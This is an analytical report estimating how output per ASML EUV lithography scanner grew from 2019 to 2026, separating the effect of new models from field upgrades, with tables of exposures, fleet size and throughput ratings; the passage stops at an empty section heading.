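# Growth in Output per EUV Scanner since 2019, and How Far It Could Continue without New Machines

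## What an EUV scanner does and how its output is counted

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. An EUV scanner projects light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres onto a silicon wafer to transfer one layer of a chip's design. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these scanners, and its customers include TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK hynix, which manufacture the leading processors and memory chips. The average scanner now processes far more wafers than it did in 2019. Some of the increase came from newer, faster models, and some came from machines that chipmakers already owned. The split between the two determines how much production could still rise if deliveries stopped.

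### How a scanner prints a layer

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, repeating the same round of steps for each one. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists the steps: deposit a film of material, coat it with light-sensitive photoresist, project the pattern, bake and develop the resist, etch away the excess material, in some cases bombard the wafer with ions, and strip off the remaining resist. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take six months.

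The scanner projects light made by a separate source, which Fomenkov (2019) describes in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*. A generator shoots molten tin droplets, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vessel. One laser pulse spreads each droplet into a wider target, and a second heats the target into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the scanner, which reflects it off a mask carrying the pattern and shrinks the image onto the wafer. Each exposure covers only 26 by 33 millimetres, so the scanner moves the wafer and exposes it again, making 96 exposures per wafer in ASML's standard test. In 2019, ASML reached 170 wafers per hour in its factory, or about 21 seconds per wafer.

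Such short wavelengths are worth the trouble because they can print smaller features. According to the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest feature a system can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ is a process factor that usually lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and cannot go below 0.25. With 13.5 nm light, an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, the smallest feature is 13 nm. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older type, use 193 nm light at an NA of 1.35, so even with a k₁ of 0.25 the smallest feature they can print in a single exposure is about 36 nm.

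DUV scanners can print finer patterns if the chipmaker splits a layer over several exposures, but this adds steps. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that the 7 nm node takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV. (A "node" is a generation of chipmaking; its name no longer measures anything on the chip.) Chipmakers therefore use EUV for what ASML calls "the most intricate layers" and print the others with DUV. ASML has also begun shipping a second kind of EUV scanner, called High-NA, which has an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm. Only a handful are running so far.

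### Why the scanners limit advanced chip production

A wafer of leading-edge processors is exposed in an EUV scanner about 20 times. Between exposures, it goes to other machines for steps such as etching and deposition. A factory whose EUV scanners can make 200,000 exposures a month can therefore finish at most about 10,000 such wafers a month, however much other equipment it has.

Chipmakers cannot get all the extra output they need just by buying more scanners. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 scanners of the 0.33 type. It planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported in October that demand would probably still exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

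Malik makes the stronger claim, in *The Future Of EUV*, that EUV is *the* bottleneck for advanced processors, and adds that more uptime and better utilisation can raise output "only to a certain limit". But Malik also describes shortages at almost every level of the AI supply chain, down to an insulating film. In January 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, found it hard to say whether processors or memory held AI back more, though he leaned towards memory (ASML, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Both kinds of chip need EUV exposures, so the scanners matter either way, but extra exposures lead to extra AI chips only where the other inputs keep up.

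### The measures

An *exposure* is one pass of one wafer through a scanner. ASML publishes running totals of these as "wafers exposed", so a wafer with 20 EUV layers adds at least 20 to the total.

The *installed base* is the number of EUV scanners at customers' sites. Outsiders usually use cumulative shipments instead, which is reasonable because ASML says about 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. That figure covers every kind of lithography system, though, and the earliest EUV machines were pre-production models that may have been retired sooner. Cumulative shipments also include machines that are not yet running. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), customers had ten High-NA scanners in operation in September 2026 and three more in transit or being installed. This lag has a smaller effect on the much larger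 fleet of ordinary EUV scanners, but it lowers measured output per scanner most in years of heavy deliveries.

*Output per scanner* is the number of exposures in a period divided by the average number of scanners in that period. If a fleet grows from 100 to 140 scanners in a year, dividing by 140 understates output per scanner, because the added scanners were in use for only part of the year.

*Dose* is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of wafer, in millijoules (mJ/cm²). Finer patterns often need a higher dose, which takes longer to deliver. On one model, the NXE:3400C, raising the dose by 50%, from 20 to 30 mJ/cm², cuts output by roughly 20%, from 170 wafers per hour to about 136. The 170 figure is from Fomenkov. The 136 is implied by a SemiWiki report on a 2022 discussion with ASML, which lists the next model at 160 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² and describes that as 18%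 better than the NXE:3400C. Output falls by a smaller percentage than the dose rises because part of each pass is spent handling and aligning the wafer, which takes the same time at any dose.

*Rated throughput* is the number of wafers per hour that ASML specifies for a model under test conditions. A rating means little without those conditions. For example, the current High-NA model is rated at 175 wafers per hour, but at 135 when it has to stitch two half-size fields together to print a large chip.

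*Availability* is the share of time in which a scanner is able to run, whether or not wafers are waiting for it. SemiWiki put the EUV fleet's availability at a little under 90% in early 2022, when DUV machines were at about 95%. The High-NA fleet stood at 84% in September 2026. ASML's definition may give a higher figure than a factory manager's would, because Fomenkov's availability chart shows a 13-week average that excludes time spent on configuration repairs and upgrades. *Utilisation* is the share of available time that the scanner spends exposing wafers. ASML can improve availability through engineering, but utilisation depends mostly on the chipmaker's orders and the flow of wafers through its factory.

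### The accounting identity

These measures fit together in one equation:

*total exposures = scanners × rated wafers per hour × hours in the period × actual-to-rated ratio*

The *actual-to-rated ratio* is the number of exposures the scanners made divided by the number they would have made running at their rated speed around the clock. A fleet of 100 scanners rated at 200 wafers per hour could in theory make 175 million exposures in a year of 8,760 hours. At a ratio of 0.4, the fleet makes 70 million, or 1,920 per scanner per day.

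The equation is true by definition, since the ratio includes whatever the other terms miss. The ratio is the product of availability, utilisation and the scanner's speed while exposing as a share of its rated speed. A scanner that is available 90% of the time, busy for 75% of that time, and running at 60% of its rated speed because of high doses has a ratio of 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 0.4. Very different combinations can give the same ratio, so the ratio alone does not show which of the three factors to work on.

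Growth rates compound too. If the number of scanners stays at 100 but upgrades raise their rating by 10% and the ratio also rises by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.44, total exposures rise by 21%.

The second term in the equation is the fleet's average rating, which faster new machines raise without making any old machine faster. Suppose a fleet has 100 scanners rated at 160 wafers per hour and ASML delivers 25 more rated at 220. The average rating rises to 172, and output per scanner rises by 7.5% if the ratio stays the same. This gain comes entirely from a change in the *fleet mix*, the shares of slower and faster models. It has to be separated from the effect of a *field upgrade*, which is hardware or software that ASML adds to a scanner already in a factory.

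A limit on deliveries, whatever its cause, stops the growth that comes from additional scanners and from a newer fleet mix. *Non-delivery growth* is the growth that field upgrades and better operation can still add.

### Exposures and finished wafers

More exposures need not mean more chips. SemiWiki's account of ASML's 2022 data shows why. ASML had charted the number of EUV layers per wafer by year, and SemiWiki's author matched the years to nodes: 10 or more layers at 5 nm in 2021, and about 20 at 3 nm in 2023. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month at 5 nm needs around 100,000 exposures. If it moves to 3 nm and still starts 10,000 wafers, it needs 200,000. Its exposures have doubled and its output of wafers is flat. (Each 3 nm wafer carries more transistors, so the chipmaker does get something for the extra passes.)

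The most recent official layer counts are in Harchandani's *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (2024), a presentation to ASML's investors. They are averages for advanced logic, meaning processors at 7 nm and below, and for DRAM, the main type of working memory. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), which relays a Korean press report, covers a single company's newest node.

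| Chips | EUV layers or exposures per wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 5 nm (2021) | 10 or more | SemiWiki |
| Logic, 3 nm (2023) | about 20 | SemiWiki |
| Samsung logic, 3 nm | 20 | TrendForce |
| Samsung logic, 2 nm | high 20s | TrendForce |
| Advanced logic, average for 2025 | 19–21 | Harchandani |
| Advanced logic, forecast for 2030 | 25–30 | Harchandani |
| DRAM, average for 2025 | 5 | Harchandani |
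| DRAM, forecast for 2030 | 7–10 | Harchandani |

The 3 nm figures agree well, though Tom's Hardware writes that TSMC's 3 nm node uses EUV on "only a handful of critical layers", which is hard to reconcile with 20. The counts have probably risen since 2024. Fouquet said at ASML's press conference in January 2026 that EUV layers were increasing at key customers, but he gave no number.

In the forecasts for 2030, Harchandani counts one High-NA exposure as two ordinary ones. He expects 4 to 6 High-NA exposures on the average logic wafer. If those are physical passes, the forecast of 25 to 30 exposures means roughly 21 to 24 passes through a scanner, hardly more than in 2025. The two-for-one rate is a convention, and Malik reports that Intel found a case where one High-NA exposure replaced three ordinary ones. Comparing ASML's totals of wafers exposed with its layer forecasts therefore requires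 checking which unit each one uses.

Exposures also outnumber finished wafers because some exposed wafers never become products. ASML expects its High-NA scanners to start supporting mass production only in 2027, but by September 2026 they had already made more than 1.35 million exposures, practically all for development and qualification. The share of such exposures must be far smaller for ordinary EUV scanners, but ASML's totals do not show it separately.

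Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin-generation AI chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM, and about 2 million EUV exposures. Multiplying the wafers by the layer counts above gives the same total: 55,000 × 20 + 6,000 × 10 + 170,000 × 5 = 2.01 million. DRAM accounts for nearly three quarters of the wafers but only about 42% of the exposures. Kandek says the 2 million exposures would take roughly 3.5 scanners. If that means a year's work, each scanner makes about 1,570 exposures a day, around 40% of what a machine rated at 160 wafers per hour would make running nonstop.

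## Wafers exposed and scanners shipped: output per scanner year by year

At industry conferences, ASML reports running totals of the wafers exposed on EUV scanners and the scanners it has shipped. Together they show that the average scanner's output grew from about 410 exposures a day in 2019 to about 925 in 2022, mostly in 2020 and 2021. No fleet-wide exposure total has been found for any date after early 2023, so output since then can only be estimated as a range.

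### ASML's two counts

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) includes a chart of total wafers exposed and total scanners shipped, which ASML presented at a workshop in June 2023. The chart gives the scanner total for every quarter, from 31 at the end of March 2019 to 190 four years later, but only six wafer totals: 4 million up to the end of 2018, followed by 10, 26, 59, 111 and 124 million.

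The totals of 10, 26 and 59 million are for the ends of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Two earlier ASML talks are consistent with those dates. *High-NA EUV Progress and Outlook* (van Schoot, 2021) gave 31 million for the first quarter of 2021, 5 million above the total for the end of 2020. *High NA EUV* (van Schoot, 2022) gave 70 million for the first quarter of 2022, 11 million above the total for the end of 2021.

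The dates of the last two totals matter more, because they are needed to tell whether output per scanner was still rising in 2022. Most likely, 111 million is the total at the end of 2022 and 124 million is the total at the end of March 2023, where the chart stops. A separate calculation by Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, supports this. Chen used a version of the data that ASML had shown a few months earlier, with five totals ending in 2022, and calculated 904 exposures per scanner per day for the last quarter of that year. If the fleet had already reached 124 million by the end of 2022, the average for the whole year would be about 1,160 a day, which is hard to reconcile with 904 in the final quarter.

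### Output per scanner, 2019 to 2022

In 2022, for example, the running total rose from 59 to 111 million, so the fleet made 52 million exposures. ASML had shipped 127 scanners by the start of the year and 181 by the end, an average of 154. Dividing 52 million by 154 scanners and 365 days gives 925 exposures per scanner per day. The table shows the same calculation for each year. Its count of 27 scanners at the end of 2018 is the 53 shipped by the end of 2019 minus the 26 shipped during 2019.

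| Period | Exposures (millions) | Running total at end (millions) | Scanners shipped | Total shipped at end | Average fleet | Exposures per scanner per day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2018 | 4 | 4 | 27 | 27 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 6 | 10 | 26 | 53 | 40 | 411 | – |
| 2020 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 85 | 69 | 634 | +54% |
| 2021 | 33 | 59 | 42 | 127 | 106 | 853 | +35% |
| 2022 | 52 | 111 | 54 | 181 | 154 | 925 | +8% |
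| Q1 2023 | 13 | 124 | 9 | 190 | 185.5 | 779 | −16% |

The fleet made 8.7 times as many exposures in 2022 as in 2019. The average number of scanners was 3.85 times as large, and output per scanner was 2.25 times as high.

Percentage growth fell every year, but the drop from 54% to 35% is mostly due to the larger base. The average scanner gained about 220 exposures a day in both 2020 and 2021. The gain then fell to 72 in 2022.

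Averaging the counts at the start and end of a year slightly overstates the fleet, because deliveries aren't quite steady. ASML shipped 9 scanners in the first quarter of 2022 and 18 in the last. With quarterly counts, output per scanner comes to 427, 667, 871 and 945 exposures a day for 2019 to 2022, and the growth rates become 56%, 31% and 8%. The tests below use the fleet averages from quarterly counts unless noted otherwise.

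### Changes within each year

Van Schoot's two extra totals split 2021 and 2022 into a first quarter and the remaining nine months.

| Period | Exposures (millions) | Average fleet | Exposures per scanner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 65.5 | 667 |
| Q1 2021 | 5 | 88.5 | 628 |
| Q2–Q4 2021 | 28 | 109 | 935 |
| Q1 2022 | 11 | 131.5 | 929 |
| Q2–Q4 2022 | 41 | 157 | 948 |
| Q1 2023 | 13 | 185.5 | 779 |

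Taken at face value, output per scanner jumped by half in the spring of 2021 and then stayed flat for almost two years. Such a sudden jump is hard to believe for a fleet of about 90 machines. Rounding could explain part of it, since a reported increase of 5 million could be anything from 4 to 6 million. The cut-off date is another possible cause. If ASML took the 31 million from a count in early March 2021, the first quarter would look much like the rest of the year. The flat stretch in 2022 is more reliable, because 929 and 948 are nearly the same and the second figure covers nine months.

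The published numbers show a drop in early 2023, but the evidence is a single quarter. Rounding alone cannot explain the drop, because even an increase of 14 million exposures instead of 13 million would give only 839 per scanner per day, compared with 925 in 2022. But the result again depends on the cut-off date. At the 2022 rate, the fleet would have needed about 76 days to make 13 million exposures, so there was no drop if the count stopped in the middle of March rather than at the end.

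### Chen's quarterly estimate

Chen estimated output for every quarter from ASML's five totals by fitting a quartic curve (a polynomial with terms up to the fourth power) to them and reading off a value for each quarter in between. Chen then divided the difference between consecutive quarters by the average number of scanners and by 90 days. By this calculation, output passed 1,000 exposures per scanner per day in a couple of quarters before dropping to 904 at the end of 2022, based on 14 million exposures and an average of 172 scanners. Chen found 904 surprisingly low for machines rated at 120 to 180 wafers per hour and considered explanations ranging from idle machines to high doses.

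The general level necessarily agrees with the tables above. The fleet made 52 million exposures in 2022, or about 950 per scanner per day, and dividing them differently between quarters does not change that average.

The ups and downs between quarters are much less reliable. A quartic has five coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any five points, which leaves no data to test the curve. A quartic through the five year-end totals gives running totals of 32.5 million for the first quarter of 2021 and 70.3 million for the first quarter of 2022, while Van Schoot reported 31 and 70 million. The 1.5 million error is small next to the running total, but it overstates the fleet's output in early 2021 by 30%.

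The same exact curve gives 951, 967, 966 and 950 exposures a day for the four quarters of 2022. All are below 1,000, and the decline at the end is under 2%. Chen's higher peak and steeper drop therefore probably come from rounding or the details of the fit. They are not good evidence that scanners became less productive in late 2022.

### Scanners shipped but not yet running

All the figures so far divide by scanners shipped, so they understate the output of a *running* scanner. By how much depends on the delay between shipment and first use, for which ASML's charts give no number. The table shows what happens if each scanner starts work one or two quarters after shipment. (The same test for 2019 would need quarterly shipments for 2018.)

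| Delay before a scanner starts | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Q1 2023 | Growth in 2021 | Growth in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 871 | 945 | 779 | 31% | 8% |
| One quarter | 759 | 966 | 1,032 | 840 | 27% | 7% |
| Two quarters | 861 | 1,080 | 1,131 | 923 | 25% | 5% |

Allowing for a two-quarter delay before new scanners start production raises output per scanner by 20% in 2022 and by 29% in 2020, when new machines made up a larger share of the fleet, so it lowers the growth rates. Some of the apparent gain in output per scanner came from the fleet getting older, with a smaller share of machines not yet installed or still under test. Every row shows the slowdown in 2022 and a drop of 18% or 19% in early 2023.

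ASML's accounts provide some evidence of the backlog's size. According to its earnings call, ASML shipped 42 EUV systems in 2023 but booked revenue on 53, so at least 11 of the 53 must have shipped before 2023. If ASML books revenue on such machines only after they pass their tests at the customer's site, at least 11 scanners were waiting at the end of 2022. A one-quarter delay between shipment and passing those tests implies 18 waiting scanners, and a two-quarter delay implies 31. The minimum of 11 is consistent with both.

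Another chart from Maas and colleagues helps to explain the weak growth in 2022. It shows that the busiest part of the fleet was still improving quickly. No scanner exposed more than half a million wafers (about 1,370 a day) in 2019, but one did in 2020, 15 did in 2021 and 51 did in 2022. The 2022 figure equals 40% of the machines ASML had shipped by the start of that year, up from 18% on the same measure in 2021.

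The 51 scanners made at least 25.5 million of the 52 million exposures in 2022. That leaves at most 26.5 million for the other hundred or so, or an average of no more than about 730 a day each. The same calculation for 2021 gives an upper limit of about 790. Because these are only upper limits, they do not prove that the slower group got worse. But the 2022 average combines two very different groups: heavily used production machines, and scanners that were new, used for development or without enough work. For judging what an established scanner can do, 1,370 a day is a better guide than 925.

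### Older models and rounding

The exposure total appears to cover every EUV scanner, while the shipment count leaves out models older than the NXE:3400B, which ASML began shipping in 2017. The calculation therefore counts wafers from the older machines but not the machines themselves, so it overstates output per scanner. The effect is largest in 2019, when the exposure total was small.

Fomenkov's chart of cumulative wafers allows a rough correction. The total rises from 1.1 million at the start of 2017 to 2 million at the start of 2018, so all EUV scanners together made about 0.9 million exposures in 2017, many of them on the older models. If those models went on making 0.9 million a year, subtracting that from each year in the first table leaves 349, 598, 830 and 909 exposures a day per scanner for 2019 to 2022. Growth becomes 71%, 39% and 10%. This correction makes early growth faster,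 whereas correcting for the delay in starting new scanners makes it slower.

Rounding affects the growth rates more than the levels. ASML rounds its totals to the nearest million, so each total could be off by up to half a million, and an annual figure by up to a million. This hardly changes the 2022 result, which lies between 907 and 943 exposures a day, but the range for 2019 is 342 to 479. Growth could have been anywhere between 24% and 97% in 2020, between 23% and 48% in 2021, and between 3% and 14% in 2022. The ranges for 2021 and 2022 do not overlap, so rounding cannot have created the slowdown in 2022. The 54% figure for 2020 is only a rough estimate.

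### The 4.5 million wafers reported in 2019

An older figure seems to contradict the start of the series. In November 2019, Fomenkov put the running total at 4.5 million wafers, made up of 2 million from 2011 to 2017 and 2.5 million "since Jan 2018". Tom's Hardware treated 4.5 million as the total up to late 2018, but the 2023 chart shows 4 million for the end of 2018.

"Since Jan 2018" has no end date, so the count may well run into 2019. The article is also not very reliable on dates. It gives an installed base of 38 scanners for the second quarter of 2018, but Fomenkov's slide gives that figure for the second quarter of 2019, which agrees with the later shipment charts. The fleet averaged half a million exposures a month in 2019, with fewer at the start of the year, so a running total of 4 million in December 2018 would have passed 4.5 million by about February or March. Alternatively,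 the total at the end of 2018 may have been just under 4.5 million, and ASML later rounded it down.

The choice affects only the 2019 figures and the growth rate for 2020. If 4.5 million is right for the end of 2018, the fleet made 5.5 million exposures in 2019, or 377 per scanner per day, and growth in 2020 was 68%.

### Shipments from 2023 to 2026

ASML's shipment record is less consistent after the 2023 chart because some sources count scanners when they ship and others count them when ASML recognises the revenue, which can fall in a different period. The two counts differ by 11 machines for 2023, but by only one for the first quarter of 2024, when ASML shipped 12 EUV systems and recognised revenue on 11 (ASML, 2024).

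| Year | EUV systems | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | Shipments, NXE:3400 and 3600 models |
| 2020 | 32 | Shipments, same models |
| 2021 | 42 | Shipments, same models |
| 2022 | 54 | Shipments, same models |
| 2023 | 42 | Shipments (revenue on 53) |
| 2024 | 44 | Systems with revenue, including High-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | A blog's figure, basis unclear |
| 2026 | about 65 | ASML's planned capacity, excluding High-NA |

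The 2024 figure comes from ASML's earnings call. The 2025 figure has the weakest source, a blog post, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). It describes the 48 units as shipments, but they may be systems for which ASML recognized revenue. The 2026 plan comes from ASML's July results. Deliveries seem to be roughly on that pace, since HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter.

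Adding these numbers to the 2022 total of 181 scanners gives about 223 at the end of 2023, 267 at the end of 2024, 315 at the end of 2025 and 380 at the end of 2026. Mixing shipment and revenue figures could put the later totals off by about ten, or 3%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about exposures.

Shipments fell well short of ASML's own plans. In June 2023, Maas and colleagues expected the company to ship 90 ordinary EUV scanners a year by 2025–2026. It shipped about half that many in 2025 and will ship around 65 in 2026. ASML is expanding again, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that Fouquet now expects to add more than the 30% the company had planned and that capacity for 2027 and 2028 is practically sold out. The machines from this expansion will add little to output in 2026.

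### How many exposures the fleet has made since

The latest fleet-wide total found for this report is 124 million wafers, from early 2023, though ASML may have published a later one. The size of the fleet is known well enough to estimate a range for the period since then.

The low case assumes that every scanner stayed at 779 exposures a day, the rate of early 2023. The middle case assumes the 2022 rate of 925. In the high case, output per scanner rises by 14% a year from 2022 and reaches an average of 1,370 a day in 2025. The whole fleet would then average what only the best 51 scanners managed in 2022. Rates in all three cases are per scanner shipped, as in the first table, and the 2026 figures assume that ASML delivers 65 machines.

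| Year | Average fleet | Low case (millions) | Middle case (millions) | High case (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 202 | 57 | 68 | 78 |
| 2024 | 245 | 70 | 83 | 108 |
| 2025 | 291 | 83 | 98 | 146 |
| 2026 | about 348 | 99 | 117 | 198 |
| Running total, end of 2026 | – | 420 | 478 | 640 |

A deep slump could have pushed output below the low case for a while, and no physical limit prevents the fleet from exceeding the high case.

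The low case looks too pessimistic. In it, output per scanner never recovered from its weakest quarter, even though ASML has since delivered faster machines. Maas and colleagues gave the NXE:3800E's specification as at least 220 wafers per hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. Even if the new scanners were used no more intensively than the old ones, they alone would have lifted the average above 925.

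Kandek's notes give the high case some support. They imply 1,570 exposures a day per scanner, and the high case reaches about 1,560 in 2026. But Kandek's figure probably describes busy scanners at leading factories, while the fleet average also includes development machines and recently delivered ones. Output in 2026 most likely lies between the middle and high cases, at 117 to 198 million exposures. Across that range, growth in output per scanner since 2022 runs from zero to about 70%.

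### High-NA scanners

ASML has disclosed more about its High-NA machines, whose wafer totals are still tiny. Intel had exposed 30,000 wafers on two of them by February 2025, according to *Intel, Imec report on high-NA EUV progress* (van Gerven, 2025). ASML stated in its annual report that customers had run more than 400,000 by the end of that year. Malik, reporting on a talk by ASML's Chris De Ruiter, gives 500,000 for December 2025. The higher number may be rounded or may include wafers that ASML exposed itself.

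The total of more than 1.35 million High-NA wafer exposures that ASML presented in September 2026 dates from mid-July, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). Most of them took place at Intel, which announced with ASML in September that it had processed more than a million High-NA wafers. These include wafers for testing and research, but a small part of the total is already production for sale, because Intel uses High-NA for selected layers of certain Core Ultra Series 3 processors.

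Between the end of 2025 and mid-July 2026, the total number of High-NA exposures grew by 850,000 to 950,000. That is about 430 to 490 exposures per scanner per day if divided among the ten scanners running in September. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the ten will have started partway through the period. Ordinary EUV scanners had about the same daily output in 2019.

High-NA machines made less than 2% of all EUV exposures in the first half of 2026, even assuming the low case for the rest of the fleet's output.

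## Faster models and upgrades to older ones

The average scanner made 2.25 times as many exposures a day in 2022 as in 2019. Faster models explain only a small part of that increase, because the fleet's average rated throughput rose by about 19% over the same period. By 2026 the average rating was about 43% above its 2019 level, and nearly all of that gain had come from new machines. Upgrades to installed scanners could have added up to another 13%, depending on how many chipmakers bought them.

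### Ratings at one dose

ASML advertised its early production models at a lower dose than its later ones. It rated the NXE:3400B at 125 wafers per hour and the NXE:3400C at 170, both at 20 mJ/cm², then switched to 30 mJ/cm² with the NXE:3600D, which it rated at 160. The NXE:3800E followed at 220. The 3600D was faster than the 3400C, and its advertised rating is lower only because of the change in dose. The 2023 roadmap by Maas and colleagues lists the 3400B at 112 wafers per hour and the 3400C at 135, figures that are roughly comparable with the later models' ratings.

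| Model | First deliveries | Advertised rating (wafers per hour) | Rating at 30 mJ/cm² | Seconds per wafer | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 125 at 20 mJ/cm² | 112 | 32.1 | – |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 170 at 20 mJ/cm² | 135 | 26.7 | 21% |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 at 30 mJ/cm² | 160 | 22.5 | 19% |
| NXE:3800E, as first delivered | 2024 | 195 at 30 mJ/cm² | 195 | 18.5 | 22% |
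| NXE:3800E, full specification | 2025 | 220 at 30 mJ/cm² | 220 | 16.4 | 13% |
| NXE:3800E, current | 2026 | 230 | 230 | 15.7 | 5% |
| NXE:3800F, planned | 2027 | 260 | 260 | 13.8 | 13% |

The last two ratings come from an April 2026 interview in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Fouquet said ASML had raised the 3800E's rating from 220 to 230 wafers per hour and the target for the 3800F from 250 to 260. He gave no dose, so the table is based on the assumption that it is still 30 mJ/cm².

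Maas and colleagues gave no dose for 112 and 135 either. For the 3400C, it is safe to assume 30 mJ/cm², because 135 almost matches the 136 implied by SemiWiki's comparison at that dose. The dose for the 3400B is less certain. An extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds per wafer on the 3400C, which drops from 170 to 135 wafers per hour. If the dose was 30 mJ/cm² for the 3400B too, its drop from 125 to 112 means the same increase adds only 3.3 seconds, and an older machine should not need less time for the same amount of light. If the 3400B also needed 5.5 seconds, its rating at 30 mJ/cm² would be about 105. One possible explanation is that its mechanics were too slow to use all the available light at 20 mJ/cm², so a higher dose added less time. Another is that the 112 refers to a dose between 20 and 30 mJ/cm².

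The current High-NA scanner's 175 wafers per hour is not directly comparable with the 3800E's 230, because Tom's Hardware gives the 175 at a higher dose, 50 mJ/cm². In 2023, Maas and colleagues expected 220 wafers per hour from this model and 150 from its predecessor, which ASML now rates at 110. Their roadmap doesn't give a dose for these figures, so the lower current figures could reflect a higher test dose, a missed target or both.

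### What made the newer models faster

The two ratings of the 3400C show roughly how a scanner's time is divided. If each 10 mJ/cm² of dose takes 5.5 seconds, a dose of 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.5 seconds. The other 10 seconds or so are spent handling the wafer, measuring it and moving it between exposures. Doubling the power of the light source would halve only the exposure time, bringing the total to 18.4 seconds per wafer, or about 195 wafers per hour. To go much faster, ASML had to speed up the mechanics as well.

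For the 3600D, ASML did some of both. Maas and colleagues list as improvements a more powerful drive laser (the laser that heats the tin), better control of the plasma, and a faster exchange of the chucks that hold the wafers.

The 3800E was a bigger redesign. Its source fires at tin droplets that move faster and arrive more often. According to Maas and colleagues, this raised the share of laser energy that becomes EUV light by 10% and brought the source above 500 watts. ASML also built wafer and mask stages that accelerate harder, and a faster wafer handler. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, 2024) attributes the model's whole gain of 60 wafers per hour to the stronger source, whose engineering Hummler led. The gain required the extra light, but the scanner could not have made full use of it with the old stages and handler.

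An upgraded 3600D is unlikely to match a 3800E. A better collector or a stronger laser can give the 3600D more light, but the 3800E's faster stages and wafer handler sit in a new lower section that it shares with the High-NA scanners. Replacing the 3600D's lower section in a working factory would be closer to rebuilding the scanner than upgrading it.

### Upgrades for the 3400 series and the 3600D

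ASML sells field upgrades, called productivity enhancement packages (PEPs), that raise a scanner's throughput. The 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues lists three, at 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. All three must be for the 3400 series, since the 3600D already runs at 160. Most likely, the 137 package is for the 3400B, a gain of 22%, and the 145 and 160 packages are for the 3400C, gains of 7% and 19%. The best package would give a 3400C the same rated throughput as a standard 3600D.

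The best evidence for upgrading the 3600D is a demonstration in late 2022, when ASML ran one at 185 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² using a collector mirror that reflects more of the light. That is 16% above the model's rating, but ASML achieved it on its own premises and did not present it as a specification for customers. ASML now seems to have an upgrade package for the 3600D. In Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July 2026 earnings call, Fouquet said that ASML could offer upgrades for every version of its EUV scanners and its immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV type. He did not say how much speed each upgrade adds.

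Chipmakers have good reasons to buy upgrades when they can. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in a video interview published by ASML (2026) that much of the upgrade business is "software led", so installation takes little machine time and the extra output is available at once. Upgrades also need no additional floor space, which has been scarce. Competition between upgrades and new scanners is limited because they often serve different nodes. In the July call, Fouquet said that customers were using new scanners at 2 nm and would do the same at 1.4 nm, while many of the upgrades were for earlier nodes.

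### How the 3800E reached its promised speed

ASML's best-documented round of field upgrades was for the 3800E. The first machine, delivered in March 2024, could process just over 195 wafers per hour, and an upgrade to 220 was planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*.

ASML had planned to start the model in a 400-watt configuration, as Maas and colleagues noted in June 2023. The source for the full specification delivers more than 500 watts.

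Bringing the 3800E up to full speed took most of 2025. In January of that year, according to AllMind's *ASML Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025), Dassen said that every 3800E shipped in 2024 had been faster than a 3600D but slower than its full specification. By then, ASML had reached 220 wafers per hour in its factory. By July, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), ASML had upgraded most of the 3800Es in the field and was delivering all new ones at full speed. It expected to upgrade the rest by the end of the year.

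The field upgrade added 25 wafers per hour, or 13%, to each 3800E that received it, without the delivery of a new machine. It belatedly brought these machines up to the 220 wafers per hour that ASML had announced before it shipped the first 3800E. It would be a mistake to project that gain forward, because a machine that has reached its specification cannot gain the same 25 wafers again, and 3800Es built since mid-2025 never had the shortfall. Entering all 3800Es at 220 from the day of delivery and then adding the field upgrade counts those 25 wafers twice.

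The step from 220 to 230 is different because it goes beyond the original specification. Tom's Hardware describes the 3800E as upgradable to 230, so machines already in factories should be able to get the upgrade too. It raises each machine's output by less than 5%.

### Revenue from upgrades

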